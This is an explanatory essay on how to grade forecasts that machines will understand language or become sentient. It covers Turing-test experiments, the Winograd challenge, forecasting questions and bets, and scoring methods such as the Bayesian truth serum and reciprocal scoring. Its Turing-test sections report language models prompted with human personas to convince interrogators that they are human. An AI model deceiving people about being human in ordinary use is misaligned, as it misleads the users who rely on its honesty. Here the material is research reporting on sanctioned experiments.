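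In *Computing Machinery and Intelligence*, Turing (1950) thought the question "Can machines think?" was "too meaningless to deserve discussion", so he replaced it with a test. In his imitation game, an interrogator exchanges typed messages with a man and a woman and tries to tell which is which, while the man tries to mislead. Turing then put a machine in the man's place and asked whether the interrogator would be wrong as often as before.

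Turing forecast that in "about fifty years' time" a computer would play the imitation game so well that, after five minutes of questioning, an average interrogator would have at most a "70 per cent chance" of identifying it correctly. *Who are you?* (2026) points out that these figures are part of the forecast, not the test. A machine that interrogators caught 70% of the time would fulfil the forecast, but it would fail the test if they caught the man whose part it took only half the time.

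Turing's forecast was about computers with a storage capacity of about a billion binary digits, or 125 megabytes, a condition people usually leave out. LLaMa-3.1-405B, one of the models that have since played the imitation game, contains 405 billion adjustable numbers, which at 16 binary digits each need about 6,500 times that much storage. Nobody has shown that a program of the size Turing had in mind could do as well.

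Turing also forecast that by the end of the twentieth century people would be able to speak of machines thinking "without expecting to be contradicted". He had dismissed as absurd the idea of using a Gallup poll to decide whether machines can think, but a poll would have been a good way to check this forecast. The forecast was wrong, since many people in 2000 would have disputed the claim that machines could think, and many still do.

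### Jones and Bergen's experiment

For decades, no program fulfilled the first forecast. Chatbots competed every year for the Loebner Prize by trying to fool a panel of judges, but according to *Does GPT-4 pass the Turing test?* (2023), none won the grand prize before the contest ended in 2020.

Jones and Bergen (2025) reported the first convincing pass in *Large Language Models Pass the Turing Test*. They recruited 126 students and 158 paid online participants. In each game, an interrogator used a split screen to message a person and a program at the same time for up to five minutes, then chose which was the person. Each participant played four games as interrogator and four as the human witness. A typical conversation had eight messages.

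Jones and Bergen gave the language models one of two prompts. In the short one, they told the model that it was in a Turing test and had to convince the interrogator that it was human, and they added some background such as recent news. In the long one, they also described a persona, an introverted young person who knows internet culture and uses slang. They included ELIZA, the rule-based program from the 1960s, to check that interrogators were paying attention.

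| Program | Interrogators chose it as the human | Interrogators were right |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.5 with persona | 73% | 27% |
| LLaMa-3.1-405B with persona | 56% | 44% |
| LLaMa-3.1-405B without persona | 38% | 62% |
| GPT-4.5 without persona | 36% | 64% |
| ELIZA | 23% | 77% |
| GPT-4o without persona | 21% | 79% |

Turing's forecast requires a figure of 70% or less in the last column. GPT-4.5 and LLaMa met this threshold even without the persona, although the students alone correctly identified each model slightly more than 70% of the time. With the persona, both models also met the harder standard of doing at least as well as the people they played against. ELIZA missed the 70% threshold by only seven points, and by less than three among the online participants, so the threshold was not very demanding.

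Going by the date of this experiment, Turing's fifty-year forecast came true 25 years late. But he forecast only that such a program would be possible, and it may have been possible a little earlier. People had judged GPT-4, released in 2023, to be human 54% of the time in a simpler version of the test, where the interrogator talks to one witness at a time.

The persona of a shy 19-year-old doubled GPT-4.5's success rate. Jones and Bergen argue that this doesn't undermine the result, because every program needs instructions. In UC San Diego's *AI Can Seem More Human Than Real Humans*, Bergen adds that the models could appear human but were less able "to figure out what it would take" to do so. Part of the skill therefore came from the researchers who wrote the prompt. The human witnesses had no such help, and might have done better with similar instructions.

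### Longer games, and a test in Finnish

Five minutes is short, so Jones and Bergen (2026) ran a second experiment with 15-minute games, reported in *Large language models pass a standard three-party Turing test*. Interrogators still couldn't pick out the language models. They chose GPT-5 as the human 59% of the time, LLaMa 56% and ELIZA 17%. In the five-minute games, online participants had chosen LLaMa 65% of the time and ELIZA 27%. The extra time may have helped interrogators a little, or both drops may be due to chance.

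Segersven and Henttonen (2026), in *Cultural Competence in Context*, expected a model to fail in Finnish because its training text contains relatively little Finnish and everyday Finnish differs markedly from the formal language. In May 2026 they had 36 judges question ChatGPT 5.2 and another participant in games lasting 30 to 100 minutes. They asked the model to write its own role prompt so that the result would depend less on the experimenters. Seventeen judges were right, 16 were wrong and three were undecided.

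This suggests that a newer model can appear human without being told how. However, 36 games is a small sample, and the result is consistent both with judges who guess at random and with judges who are right about two-thirds of the time.

### What a pass shows

Turing imagined interrogators asking for sonnets, sums and chess moves, but in Jones and Bergen's first experiment, interrogators made small talk in 61% of games and tested knowledge or reasoning in only 12%. When they explained their choices, they most often mentioned style, such as a typo. Some of their most accurate decisions came from noticing that a witness didn't know something any AI would know. Bergen concludes that the test increasingly measures "humanlikeness". Turing may have expected some of this, since the witness in his sample dialogue takes half a minute to add two numbers and is off by 100.

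A machine can therefore fail by knowing too much, and failing that way isn't evidence that it lacks understanding. But ignorance and typos aren't enough to pass, because the machine has to reply suitably to whatever a stranger types, and more convincingly than a real person about half the time. Segersven and Henttonen think that people who dismiss this as mimicry underestimate how much competence a fluent conversation takes.

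In *Generalizing the Turing Test to Interactive Agents* (2026), AI models tried to imitate one another, and ranking them by their success gave roughly the same order as ordinary tests of ability. This suggests that imitation draws on general ability. But a ranking can't show whether the top models understand language or are just better at performing well without understanding it.

### The Winograd Schema Challenge

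Around 2010, the computer scientist Hector Levesque proposed a test that he thought would be easier to mark than Turing's and harder to pass by trickery. In a typical item, the machine has to work out what "it" refers to in the sentence "The trophy doesn't fit in the brown suitcase because it's too large." Changing "large" to "small" changes the answer from the trophy to the suitcase. The test is called the Winograd Schema Challenge, after Terry Winograd, who used a similar pair of sentences in his 1972 thesis.

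*The Defeat of the Winograd Schema Challenge* (Kocijan, Davis and colleagues, 2022) describes the rules for writing test items. An item could not be a sentence about women who stop taking pills because "they" are pregnant, since pills can't be pregnant. Writers also had to avoid a sentence about a racecar going "fast", because "racecar" and "fast" often appear together in text. Examiners would use one randomly chosen sentence from each pair, so a simple rule such as "pick the nearest noun" would be right only half the time.

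People solve the suitcase puzzle without noticing it is a puzzle, apparently because they know how objects fit into containers. Levesque and his collaborators inferred that a machine would need the same knowledge and the ability to reason with it. They also thought a machine with this knowledge would know much more about the everyday world. On that reasoning, a high score would be evidence of understanding.

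At the only competition, in 2016, the best of six programs scored 58% on a preliminary set of pronoun problems. In May 2019, Kocijan and a different group of colleagues reached 72.5% on the standard set of 273 sentences, and by November another team reached 90.1%. People score about 95%. The successful programs were language models trained first on huge amounts of text and then on similar problems.

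Kocijan and colleagues, who include several of the challenge's creators, then denied that its defeat showed common sense in machines. One reason was that 37 of the 273 sentences could be solved through word associations. In one, a tree crashes through a roof and the owner has to get "it" repaired, and "repaired" is more closely associated with roofs than with trees. When other researchers corrected for such flaws, lenient marking and practice on similar puzzles, existing models scored significantly lower.

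A more basic mistake was to assume that because people use common sense to solve these puzzles, machines must too. Kocijan and colleagues accept that they had no solid argument for this assumption. They also point out that the puzzles cover little of what people know. For example, hardly any concern what one person believes about another's beliefs. A model trained on pronoun puzzles might also be unable to use the same knowledge for other tasks.

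These are good reasons to think that the 2019 scores were weak evidence of understanding, but they are not evidence that the models lacked it. To argue that the models lacked understanding, Kocijan and colleagues relied on the nonsensical answers that language models often gave at the time, and those models are now several generations old.

### Tests in forecasting questions and bets

Metaculus has used both tests to decide when "weakly general" AI has arrived. Under its criteria, a single system has to

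- pass a Turing test of the kind that would have won the Loebner Prize's silver award;
- score at least 90% on a robust version of the Winograd Schema Challenge;
- do as well as the top quarter of students on the mathematics section of the SAT, an American college entrance exam, from images of the pages;
- explore all 24 rooms of the video game *Montezuma's Revenge* after less than 100 hours of play.

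This appears to be the question whose forecast swung widely between 2020 and 2022. In February 2026, the business professor Ethan Mollick counted every item except the video game as met, according to Blockchain.News' *Metacalculus Bet Update* (2026). But he credited the Turing test to GPT-4.5, the pronouns to GPT-3 and the mathematics to GPT-4. Metaculus requires one system to do everything and to be integrated enough to explain its answers, for example to a Winograd question. Charles Ortiz, an AI researcher, suggested in 2013 that the original Winograd challenge should require explanations, but its creators left them out because they had no clear way to mark them.

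The forecast date depends on whichever item takes longest, and Mollick's remaining item was a video game from the 1980s. Someone who reads only the title might mistake the date for a forecast of when machines will understand language.

Metaculus also has a harder question about general AI, which Manifold copies for its prediction market in *When will the first general AI system be devised*. The Metaculus question requires a two-hour conversation in which participants can exchange text, images and audio, and judges are told to ask difficult questions. On a related Metaculus question, *When will an AI first pass a long, informed, adversarial Turing test?* (2022), the median forecast in October 2025 was May 2029. Jones and Bergen's results don't settle either question, because their interrogators had no special training and at most 15 minutes.

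The best-known bet on the subject uses the Turing test. In Kapor and Kurzweil (2002), *By 2029 no computer*, the software entrepreneur Mitch Kapor predicts that no machine will have passed the test by 2029, and Ray Kurzweil takes the other side. The $20,000 stakes will go to charity. Kurzweil (2002), *A wager on the Turing test*, sets out the rules. A committee arranges sessions of at least three trials, and in each trial judges interview the candidates and then vote.

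The Long Now Foundation, which administers the bet, apparently has not announced a winner. In July 2025, traders on Manifold's *Will Ray Kurzweil win his 2029 Turing Test bet with Mitchell Kapor?* gave Kurzweil a 60% chance. That October, Metaculus forecasters answering Barnett (2020), *Before 2030, will an AI complete the Turing Test*, gave him 85%. AI has advanced a great deal since then, so his chances are probably better now, provided that somebody organises the trials in time.

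### Moving the goalposts

Critics sometimes accept a test and then, after a machine passes it, say that the test never measured understanding. People often accuse them of moving the goalposts, and the critics reply that they have learned something about the test. Either side can be right. It helps to ask how likely each person thought it was, before the result, that a machine without understanding would pass.

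Suppose Ann thinks there is a 20% chance that a program understands language. She expects it to pass a test with probability 90% if it understands and 5% if it doesn't. If it passes, the likelihood ratio is 0.90/0.05, or 18, and her credence should rise to 82%. Ben also starts at 20% and agrees with the 90% estimate, but he has always thought that a program without understanding would have an 80% chance of passing. His likelihood ratio is only 1.125, so his credence should rise to 22%. Ben can remain doubtful after the program passes without changing his standards, whereas Ann would need a reason to revise her 5% estimate.

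The cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter was in Ben's position. In February 2011 he wrote to Ernest Davis, one of the creators of the Winograd challenge, that it would inspire "ultra-clever brute-force techniques" without addressing the problem of understanding. Another researcher, Ed Hovy, predicted that a smart graduate student would solve it, and Kocijan was a graduate student when he made his breakthrough.

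The challenge's creators were in Ann's position. They changed their minds after the machines succeeded, but they had new evidence about how the machines had done it. They also admitted that their earlier belief was wrong, which is better than pretending to have doubted it all along.

A reasonable rule is to give an objection to a test full weight if the critic raised it before the machine passed. A critic who objects afterward should provide new evidence about how the machine passed. In both cases, the critic should name a result that would change their mind.

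The rule needs care because somebody has already made almost every possible objection. Jones and Bergen mention a count of more than 800 claims and counterarguments about the Turing test. A critic who once endorsed the test and now rejects it has still moved the goalposts, even if someone else doubted the test earlier. Searle objected to judging understanding by conversation long before any machine passed, so his followers haven't moved the goalposts. But no conversation could change their minds, so they and their opponents can't use one to settle a forecast.

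In 2022 Gary Marcus, one of Kocijan's co-authors, named five tests in advance and offered Elon Musk a bet on whether AI would pass them by 2029. Musk never replied to the offer. One test, as Marcus and Wadhwa (2022) describe it, was to turn arbitrary written proofs from the mathematical literature into a form that a computer can check. AI systems now do this with difficult new proofs, so Marcus should count that as a success, or close to one.

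Kurzweil has also refused to accept a premature claim that a machine had passed the Turing test, though accepting it would have helped him. *How hard should the Turing test be?* (2014) reports that he found the chatbot Eugene Goostman inadequate after people said it had passed, and that he expected a long period of dubious claims. He was applying standards he had agreed to in 2002, so nobody could fairly accuse him of changing them.

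### Understating what machines can do

Critics can also err by treating old failures as current. In *The Dangers of Underclaiming*, Samuel Bowman describes a 2017 experiment that added distracting sentences to reading tests. The best system scored 81 out of 100 on the original test, but only 39 and 50 on two of the altered versions. By 2019, a newer model scored 69 and 77 on those versions, but researchers kept citing the 2017 results as a weakness of "current" systems. Similarly, the language model BERT did slightly worse than chance on one version of the Winograd puzzles when it had only a few examples to learn from, while a later model, DeBERTa, reached 96%.

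Part of the problem is that published analyses lag behind the newest models. Bowman looked at ten papers from a 2021 conference that analysed the weaknesses of language models, and found a median gap of nearly three years between a model's release and the analysis. Someone who compares the latest successes with the latest published failures is therefore comparing different generations of models.

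Some tests also contain only questions that a particular model has already got wrong. Any model that makes mistakes would score zero on a test built from its own errors, and so would a careful person on a test built from the questions where she disagreed with the majority. Bowman recommends that anyone who reports a failure say which model failed, whether better ones exist, and whether the test was designed to trick that model.

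He thinks exaggerating successes is also a problem, and gives the example of a 2018 claim that machines had matched human translators. But he worries that researchers who understate progress will lose credibility with the people who use these systems and can see that they work, and will leave society less prepared for more capable ones. The lesson for forecasts of understanding is to grade them against the best model available on the forecast date. A 2025 forecast, for example, should not be graded against the failures of 2022.

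### Grading "machines will understand language by 2025"

Suppose someone made this prediction in 2015, and take "by 2025" to mean by the end of that year.

If understanding is a matter of performance, the prediction came true for short conversations. GPT-4.5 passed Jones and Bergen's test in time, and machines had solved the pronoun puzzles six years earlier. Judges had also counted three of the 2016 survey's language milestones as met by early 2023. Someone who requires a two-hour conversation with experts would have to call the prediction unproven, because no machine had passed such a test. But grading it true seems fairer, because the prediction didn't mention experts and most people don't demand that much questioning by experts before they agree that someone understands English.

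On the view that understanding requires grounding in the world, whether the prediction came true depends on how much contact with the world is enough. A system that learned only from text fails by definition, as in the octopus argument. Bowman points out that under this strict standard, a translation program that built a rich internal model of the world from language alone would be working without meaning, even if it consulted that model for every sentence. But the leading models of 2025 had also learned from images, and he notes that the argument supports no strong prediction about such models. The prediction was true if connecting words with pictures is enough, and false if understanding requires a body or goals of one's own.

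Segersven and Henttonen report that in a test among rock climbers, a language model got the slang and the facts of climbing right but could not talk convincingly about fear or the discipline of training. This fits the grounding view, but a person who had never climbed might fail in the same way, and nobody would conclude that they didn't understand English.

If understanding comes in degrees, the prediction can't be judged true or false, because it doesn't say how much understanding it requires. If a panel put a fluent adult at 1 and a program that matches keywords at 0, and rated the best models of 2025 at 0.7, the prediction would be true with a threshold of 0.6 and false with a threshold of 0.8. A single rating would also hide differences between topics, since the same models could score 0.9 in small talk and 0.4 in conversations about climbing. On this view, the forecaster should have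 specified a level of understanding and a kind of conversation.

The choice of view greatly affects a forecaster's record. If she gave the prediction a 70% chance, her Brier score is 0.09 when the judge says "true" and 0.49 when the judge says "false". Her 70% was the probability that machines would understand language, not the share of it they would understand, so the panel's rating of 0.7 doesn't justify giving her a perfect score of 0.

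## Judging sentience forecasts when the outcome cannot be observed

The people Caviola and Saad surveyed in early 2025 gave a median 4.5% chance that a digital mind would exist by the end of that year. Eleven months after the year ended, nobody can say whether one existed by then. The respondents' forecast of 20% by 2030 may never be resolved either.

### Why 2030 may not settle it

A forecaster of language understanding can name a test in advance, even if people later argue about what passing it shows. No test of sentience has enough support to be used this way. Suppose a company builds a machine with a global workspace in 2029, before a forecast's deadline for a conscious machine. Someone who accepts global workspace theory will say that the forecast has come true, and someone who thinks consciousness requires a living body will say that it hasn't, though both have the same evidence. *AI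 and Consciousness* accepts that AI designs are beginning to resemble those that many consciousness scientists associate with conscious systems, but also that the resemblance may be "empty mimicry".

Asking a machine whether it is sentient doesn't help much, because it can learn to report feelings from human text. Developers also train models in how to answer questions about consciousness, so a denial is no more informative than a claim of sentience. Caviola and Saad's respondents expected a minority of systems that feel nothing to persistently claim to have experiences, and a minority of digital minds to persistently deny having any.

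Experts may still disagree in 2030. *The Sentience Readiness Index* (2026) points out that they already disagree about whether conscious AI exists and when it might. Their standards may also shift. One of Caviola and Saad's respondents observed that people used to expect digital minds before artificial general intelligence and now expect the reverse, perhaps because the evidence has built up too gradually for anyone to notice. Caviola and Saad think the standard for general intelligence is harder to move because it refers to what people can do, and there are fewer and fewer human tasks that machines can't do.

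Caviola and Saad counted only digital minds with roughly a human's capacity for welfare, so a judge would also have to measure that capacity. In the survey's questionnaire, *Forecasting Digital Minds Takeoff Scenarios* (2025), they warned participants that most questions had "less precise resolution criteria" than those in other forecasting surveys.

### Forecasting what people will believe

Some forecasters predict what people will believe about sentience, because a survey can measure that. In *PhilPapers survey mini-series*, the Metaculus user Pablo (2019) asked how philosophers would answer a question about the consciousness of future AI systems in the 2020 PhilPapers survey. The combined prediction of 59 forecasters was 52.7%, and the result was 39.19%. Both figures are percentages of philosophers, not probabilities that AI will be conscious.

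About 1,090 philosophers answered the survey's question about which groups have "some members" that are conscious. The options ranged from adult humans to particles, and the question specified no date. Of those who answered, 39.2% accepted or leaned towards accepting future AI systems, slightly more than the 34.5% who accepted flies. Another 26.8% rejected future AI systems, and about a third did neither.

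The forecasters' error depends on whether the undecided third is counted. Their prediction was 13.5 points too high on the official count, which includes the undecided. Among philosophers who took a side, 59% accepted future AI systems, so the prediction was nearly 7 points too low by that measure. A forecaster could have understood philosophers' views quite well and still missed the official figure by forgetting that many would not take a side.

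Metaculus users did better on *In the 2021 AIMS survey, what percentage of US adults answered “Yes”*, which concerned whether it could ever be possible for robots or AIs to be sentient. They predicted that 38.6% would say yes, and 34.8% did. But wording can change such results considerably, so to predict opinion well, a forecaster needs to know how the survey will word its question. Caviola and Saad cite two later surveys of the public, in which 38% thought AI sentience was possible but only about 25% thought AI could ever have "real feelings".

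Other questions concern one person's opinion. In November 2023 the Metaculus user will_aldred posted *Will Rob Long believe there is conscious AI before 2030?* and *Will David Chalmers believe there is conscious AI before 2030?*. By November 2025 the forecasts were 61% for Long (28 forecasters) and 57% for Chalmers (18 forecasters).

Questions about whether a particular philosopher will call a machine sentient measure how forecasters expect AI and the arguments about it to develop, and how willing they think he is to change his mind publicly, but not whether he will be right. The choice of philosopher also matters a great deal, because a machine that convinces Chalmers might not convince Seth.

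Someone also has to decide how confident a person must be to count as believing something. In Asterisk's *Are AIs People?*, an interviewer pressed Long for his own odds that AIs are moral patients, meaning beings whose interests matter for their own sake. He gave 5% for the systems of the time and 40% by 2030. If believing something means giving it more than a 50% chance, 40% doesn't count as belief, though many people would consider it alarmingly high.

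### The Bayesian truth serum

Researchers who ask for opinions also want honest answers, but they can't pay people for being right when nobody knows the right answer. In 2004 Drazen Prelec proposed a way around this, called the Bayesian truth serum. As *Mechanisms for belief elicitation without ground truth* (2024) explains, each respondent answers a question and also predicts how other people's answers will be distributed. If she chooses answer k, her score is

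ln(xₖ / yₖ) + α × Σ xⱼ ln(pⱼ / xⱼ).

Here xₖ is the share of respondents who chose k, and yₖ is the geometric mean of the shares that respondents predicted for it. Her prediction for each answer j is pⱼ, Σ means adding up over all the answers, and α sets the weight of her predictions. The first term is positive if her answer is more common than people predicted. The second term is zero if she predicts every share exactly, and negative otherwise.

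Suppose researchers answer yes or no to "Will a machine with experiences exist by 2030?", and 30% say yes. Those who say yes predict that 40% of respondents will say yes, and those who say no predict that 15% will. The geometric mean of the predictions is about 20% for "yes" and 77% for "no". With α set to 1, the scores are as follows.

| | Says yes | Says no |
|---|---|---|
| Score for the answer | 0.40 | −0.09 |
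| Score for the prediction | −0.02 | −0.07 |
| Total | 0.38 | −0.16 |

"Yes" scores higher because it was surprisingly common. But a researcher who believes "no" would have had no reason to lie, because she expected only 15% to say yes. If she had been right, and each side had made the same predictions, "yes" would have scored −0.15 and "no" 0.05. People tend to treat their own opinion as evidence of what others think, so each side expects its honest answer to be the surprisingly common one.

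The method works only when answers fall into categories, so a forecaster who wants to answer "20%" would have to choose a range such as 10–30%. *Mitigating LLM sycophancy with RL-based fine-tuning* (2026) describes two conditions that Prelec identified as weakening the incentive to be honest, and both seem likely to apply to sentience. One is that people already know how others answer. If everyone has read the earlier surveys and correctly predicts 30%, then x equals y, the first term is zero for either answer, and lying does not lower the score. The other is that people give the same answer for different reasons. One researcher may say "no" because she thinks only living things can be conscious, and another because he thinks engineers need until 2040.

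Even when it works, the truth serum rewards people only for honestly reporting what they think. In the example, "yes" won because of what researchers believed and predicted. Its score would be the same whether or not any machine ever felt anything.

### Reciprocal scoring

*Reciprocal Scoring* (Karger, Monrad and colleagues, 2021) proposes a simpler method that does work with numerical forecasts. It divides forecasters with strong records into two teams and rewards each forecaster for coming close to the other team's median. Astral Codex Ten's *Mantic Monday 11/15* explains that if everyone expects the others to aim for accuracy, the most accurate answer is the natural one to converge on.

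Forecasters could also converge on a lazy answer. Karger and colleagues imagine three people predicting how many deaths pandemics will cause over the next century. All three might say zero without thinking, 100 million after a quick search, or 500 million after serious modelling. In each case they all win the prize, and nobody can gain by changing her answer alone. But if they know that one of them always does the serious modelling, and expect anyone who does it to get the same figure, only the third outcome is stable.

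Karger and colleagues tested the method on 1,284 people, who predicted ten quantities about a month ahead, such as temperatures, oil prices and Covid cases. One group could win prizes for accuracy, another could win prizes for matching a panel of superforecasters, and a control group entered a lottery. The median standardised error scores, where lower is better, were −0.53 for the accuracy group, −0.52 for the matching group and −0.34 for the control group. On a second measure, which used each person's whole range of predictions, the accuracy group did slightly better than the matching group.

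This is good evidence that reciprocal scoring makes people try harder on questions about oil and weather. Superforecasters earned their reputations on questions whose answers became known, so predicting their forecasts is a sensible way to predict the truth on such questions, but nobody has a record on machine sentience. Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock still recommend the method in *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk* for long-range scenarios that are hard to score objectively, and it may well produce more careful forecasts than no incentive would. But the forecasts would depend on who was on the panel. Judging by Caviola and Saad's survey, two teams of digital-minds researchers might converge on about 50% for a digital mind by 2040, and two teams of professional forecasters on about 15%.

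### How well specialists predicted one another

Caviola and Saad asked participants to predict the median answer in their own field to the question about 2040. Participants also predicted their peers' estimates of how many citizens would believe in digital minds ten years after the first one. Caviola and Saad used the accuracy of these predictions to help set performance payments and to see whether people who understood their peers better held different views. The table shows the results for 2040.

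| Field | Average prediction of the field's median | Actual median |
|---|---|---|
| AI research and policy | 32% | 50% |
| Digital-minds research | 42% | 50.5% |
| Philosophy and other academic fields | 33.2% | 35% |
| Professional forecasting | 30.4% | 15% |
| No specific expertise | 32% | 31.5% |

The philosophers and other academics, whom Caviola and Saad call "remarkably accurate", may have been lucky. Four of the five groups predicted between 30% and 34%, while their actual medians ranged from 15% to 50%. People in most fields seem to have guessed about a third, which was close in two cases.

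Accuracy had no reliable connection with participants' other answers, including their dates for the first digital mind. Of about 50 correlations, four passed the usual threshold for statistical significance, when chance alone would produce two or three. None passed after Caviola and Saad corrected for the number of tests. They noticed that better peer forecasters expected digital minds to multiply faster after the first one. The pattern held for all four population sizes they asked about, but someone who expects a million soon will probably expect a billion soon too, so these are not really four separate findings.

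Caviola and Saad add that a good peer forecaster may simply have guessed who else was taking the survey. That skill would help in winning the payments, but not much in predicting when machines will have experiences.

### Errors that everyone shares

None of these peer methods can detect a mistake that everyone makes. Suppose the best possible reasoning would support a forecast of t, but each forecaster says t + b + e, where b is an error they all share and e is her own. Across a large group the individual errors roughly cancel, so the average forecast is about t + b. Her forecast therefore differs from the average by about e, however large b is. For example, if t is 5%, the shared error is 30 points and her own error is 2 points, she says 37%. She will probably win a prize because she is only 2 points from the average, even though she is 32 points above the best forecast.

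Karger and colleagues rule out shared bias in their mathematical model by assuming that each forecaster's information is right on average. Their practical remedy for bias is to recruit people with good records, but those people can also share an error. Experts and superforecasters both underestimated AI's progress on tests between 2022 and 2025. If the organisers had scored each group only on how well it predicted the other's forecasts, both might have done well, and only the test results could have exposed the mistake. A shared mistake about whether computers can be conscious might never be discovered, because the outcome cannot be observed.

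Reciprocal scoring can also discourage people from using what they know. A forecaster who has read an important article in an obscure language can expect a better score if she ignores it when she thinks the other team hasn't seen it. Karger and colleagues suggest using large teams. If each of 50 opponents has an independent 10% chance of finding the article, the chance that all of them miss it is 0.5%. For sentience, though, the important discovery might be a philosophical argument, and all 50 opponents could read it without being convinced.

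### Checking whether forecasts are consistent

Some mistakes can be seen without an outcome or a panel, such as a probability that falls as the horizon lengthens. Caviola and Saad's medians do not fall in this way, but individuals can make similar mistakes. Karger and colleagues excluded 72 of their original 1,479 participants for giving logically impossible forecasts on at least two questions.

A forecaster's present credence should also equal the average of the credences she might have later, weighted by how likely she thinks each one is. Suppose she thinks new research has a 25% chance of raising her credence in conscious machines by 2030 to 50%, and a 75% chance of lowering it to 10%. Her credence now should be 0.25 × 0.50 + 0.75 × 0.10, or 20%. If she says 20% but is sure that she will say 30% next year, she already has a reason to say 30%. She can change her forecast a lot after a surprise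 without being at fault, but she should already have accounted for any drift she can predict.

The forecasts about Long show how hard this rule is to apply. In November 2024, according to a list beside will_aldred's question about Chalmers, Metaculus users gave a 25% chance that he would believe in conscious AI before 2030. A year later they gave 61%. If a forecaster starts at probability p and updates correctly until the question resolves, the squares of her changes should add up, on average, to p(1 − p), which is about 0.19 for a 25% start. The rise to 61% contributes 0.13. Because 61% is still very uncertain, later changes should add another 0.61 × 0.39, or 0.24, on average. The total is 0.37, about twice the amount expected at the start.

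This is weak evidence that the earlier forecast was too low or the later one too high, but a single question can't establish it. The forecasters may have had a good reason to change their minds. There were also so few of them that a handful of newcomers could have moved the combined forecast without anyone changing their mind. The rule would be more informative if the same people answered twenty questions every year and nearly always moved in the same direction.

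Long's figures of 5% and 40% by 2030 concern different systems, so the increase is not a predictable drift in his credence. He can expect future systems to be better candidates without expecting to change his mind about the old ones. If he also gave a 40% chance to conscious AI by 2030, the rule would allow him at most an 80% chance that his credence would reach 50%, because an 80% chance of ending at 50% and a 20% chance of ending at zero average out to 40%. The Metaculus forecast of 61% is therefore compatible with a credence of 40%.

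Median dates don't have to obey the rule. In the earlier example of a constant yearly chance, the median is always 66 years away, so the median date moves one year later each year the event doesn't happen. This drift is predictable, but it isn't a fault. The number to check is the chance that the event happens by a fixed year, such as 2092.

A forecaster can be consistent and still be wrong. Someone who has always given conscious machines a probability of zero passes all these tests, and so does someone who is certain that thermostats are conscious.

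### Scoring the observable part

Forecasters can also separate the observable part of a forecast from the unobservable part. Chalmers did this when he multiplied the chance that certain systems would exist by the chance that they would be conscious. Suppose two forecasters both give an 80% chance that by 2030 a machine will have senses, a memory that lasts for months and goals that stay stable across conversations. One gives such a machine a 5% chance of being conscious and the other gives it 90%, so their overall forecasts are 4% and 72%. If the machine appears, both get an excellent Brier score of 0.04 on the observable part. That score is a reason to trust both forecasters about engineering, but it doesn't show which overall forecast was better.

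Shiller and colleagues' Digital Consciousness Model separates experts' ratings of indicators from the theories used to interpret them. A forecaster could predict how experts will rate the systems of 2030, and readers could interpret those ratings using whichever theory they prefer. This works best for concrete indicators, such as solving unfamiliar visual puzzles. It works less well for "attention", because experts could argue about whether a system has it for almost as long as they argue about consciousness.

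*Estimating the Scale of Digital Minds* (2026) defines digital minds by observable traits such as agency, personality and intelligence, and estimates that there could be hundreds of millions of them by the early 2030s. This doesn't contradict Caviola and Saad's 20% chance of at least one by 2030, because their definition requires subjective experience. But a news article that gave both figures without the definitions would confuse readers.

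We can also observe what a machine says. On a Metaculus question by isinlor (2020), forecasters gave a 64% chance that an artificial general intelligence will claim to be conscious. A judge could resolve this from a transcript. The answer would help a company prepare for customers who believe such claims, but it would be weak evidence about whether the machine experiences anything.

Scoring the observable part of a forecast seems the most useful of these methods for deciding when to take precautions. An AI company could commit to starting welfare assessments when a model has a lasting memory and stable goals, and forecasts of that date could then be checked. A legislature that wants to know whether voters will demand rights for machines should ask for forecasts of public opinion, because voters' beliefs will matter even if they are mistaken.

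Peer prediction is more useful to someone running a survey, who wants respondents to think hard and answer honestly. A reader who can't test two published forecasts can still check whether each is consistent. Caviola and Saad plan to repeat their survey every year, which would let readers check for predictable drift. They also suggest adding short-term questions, such as whether digital minds' rights will become a political issue within two years, so that some answers can be scored soon.
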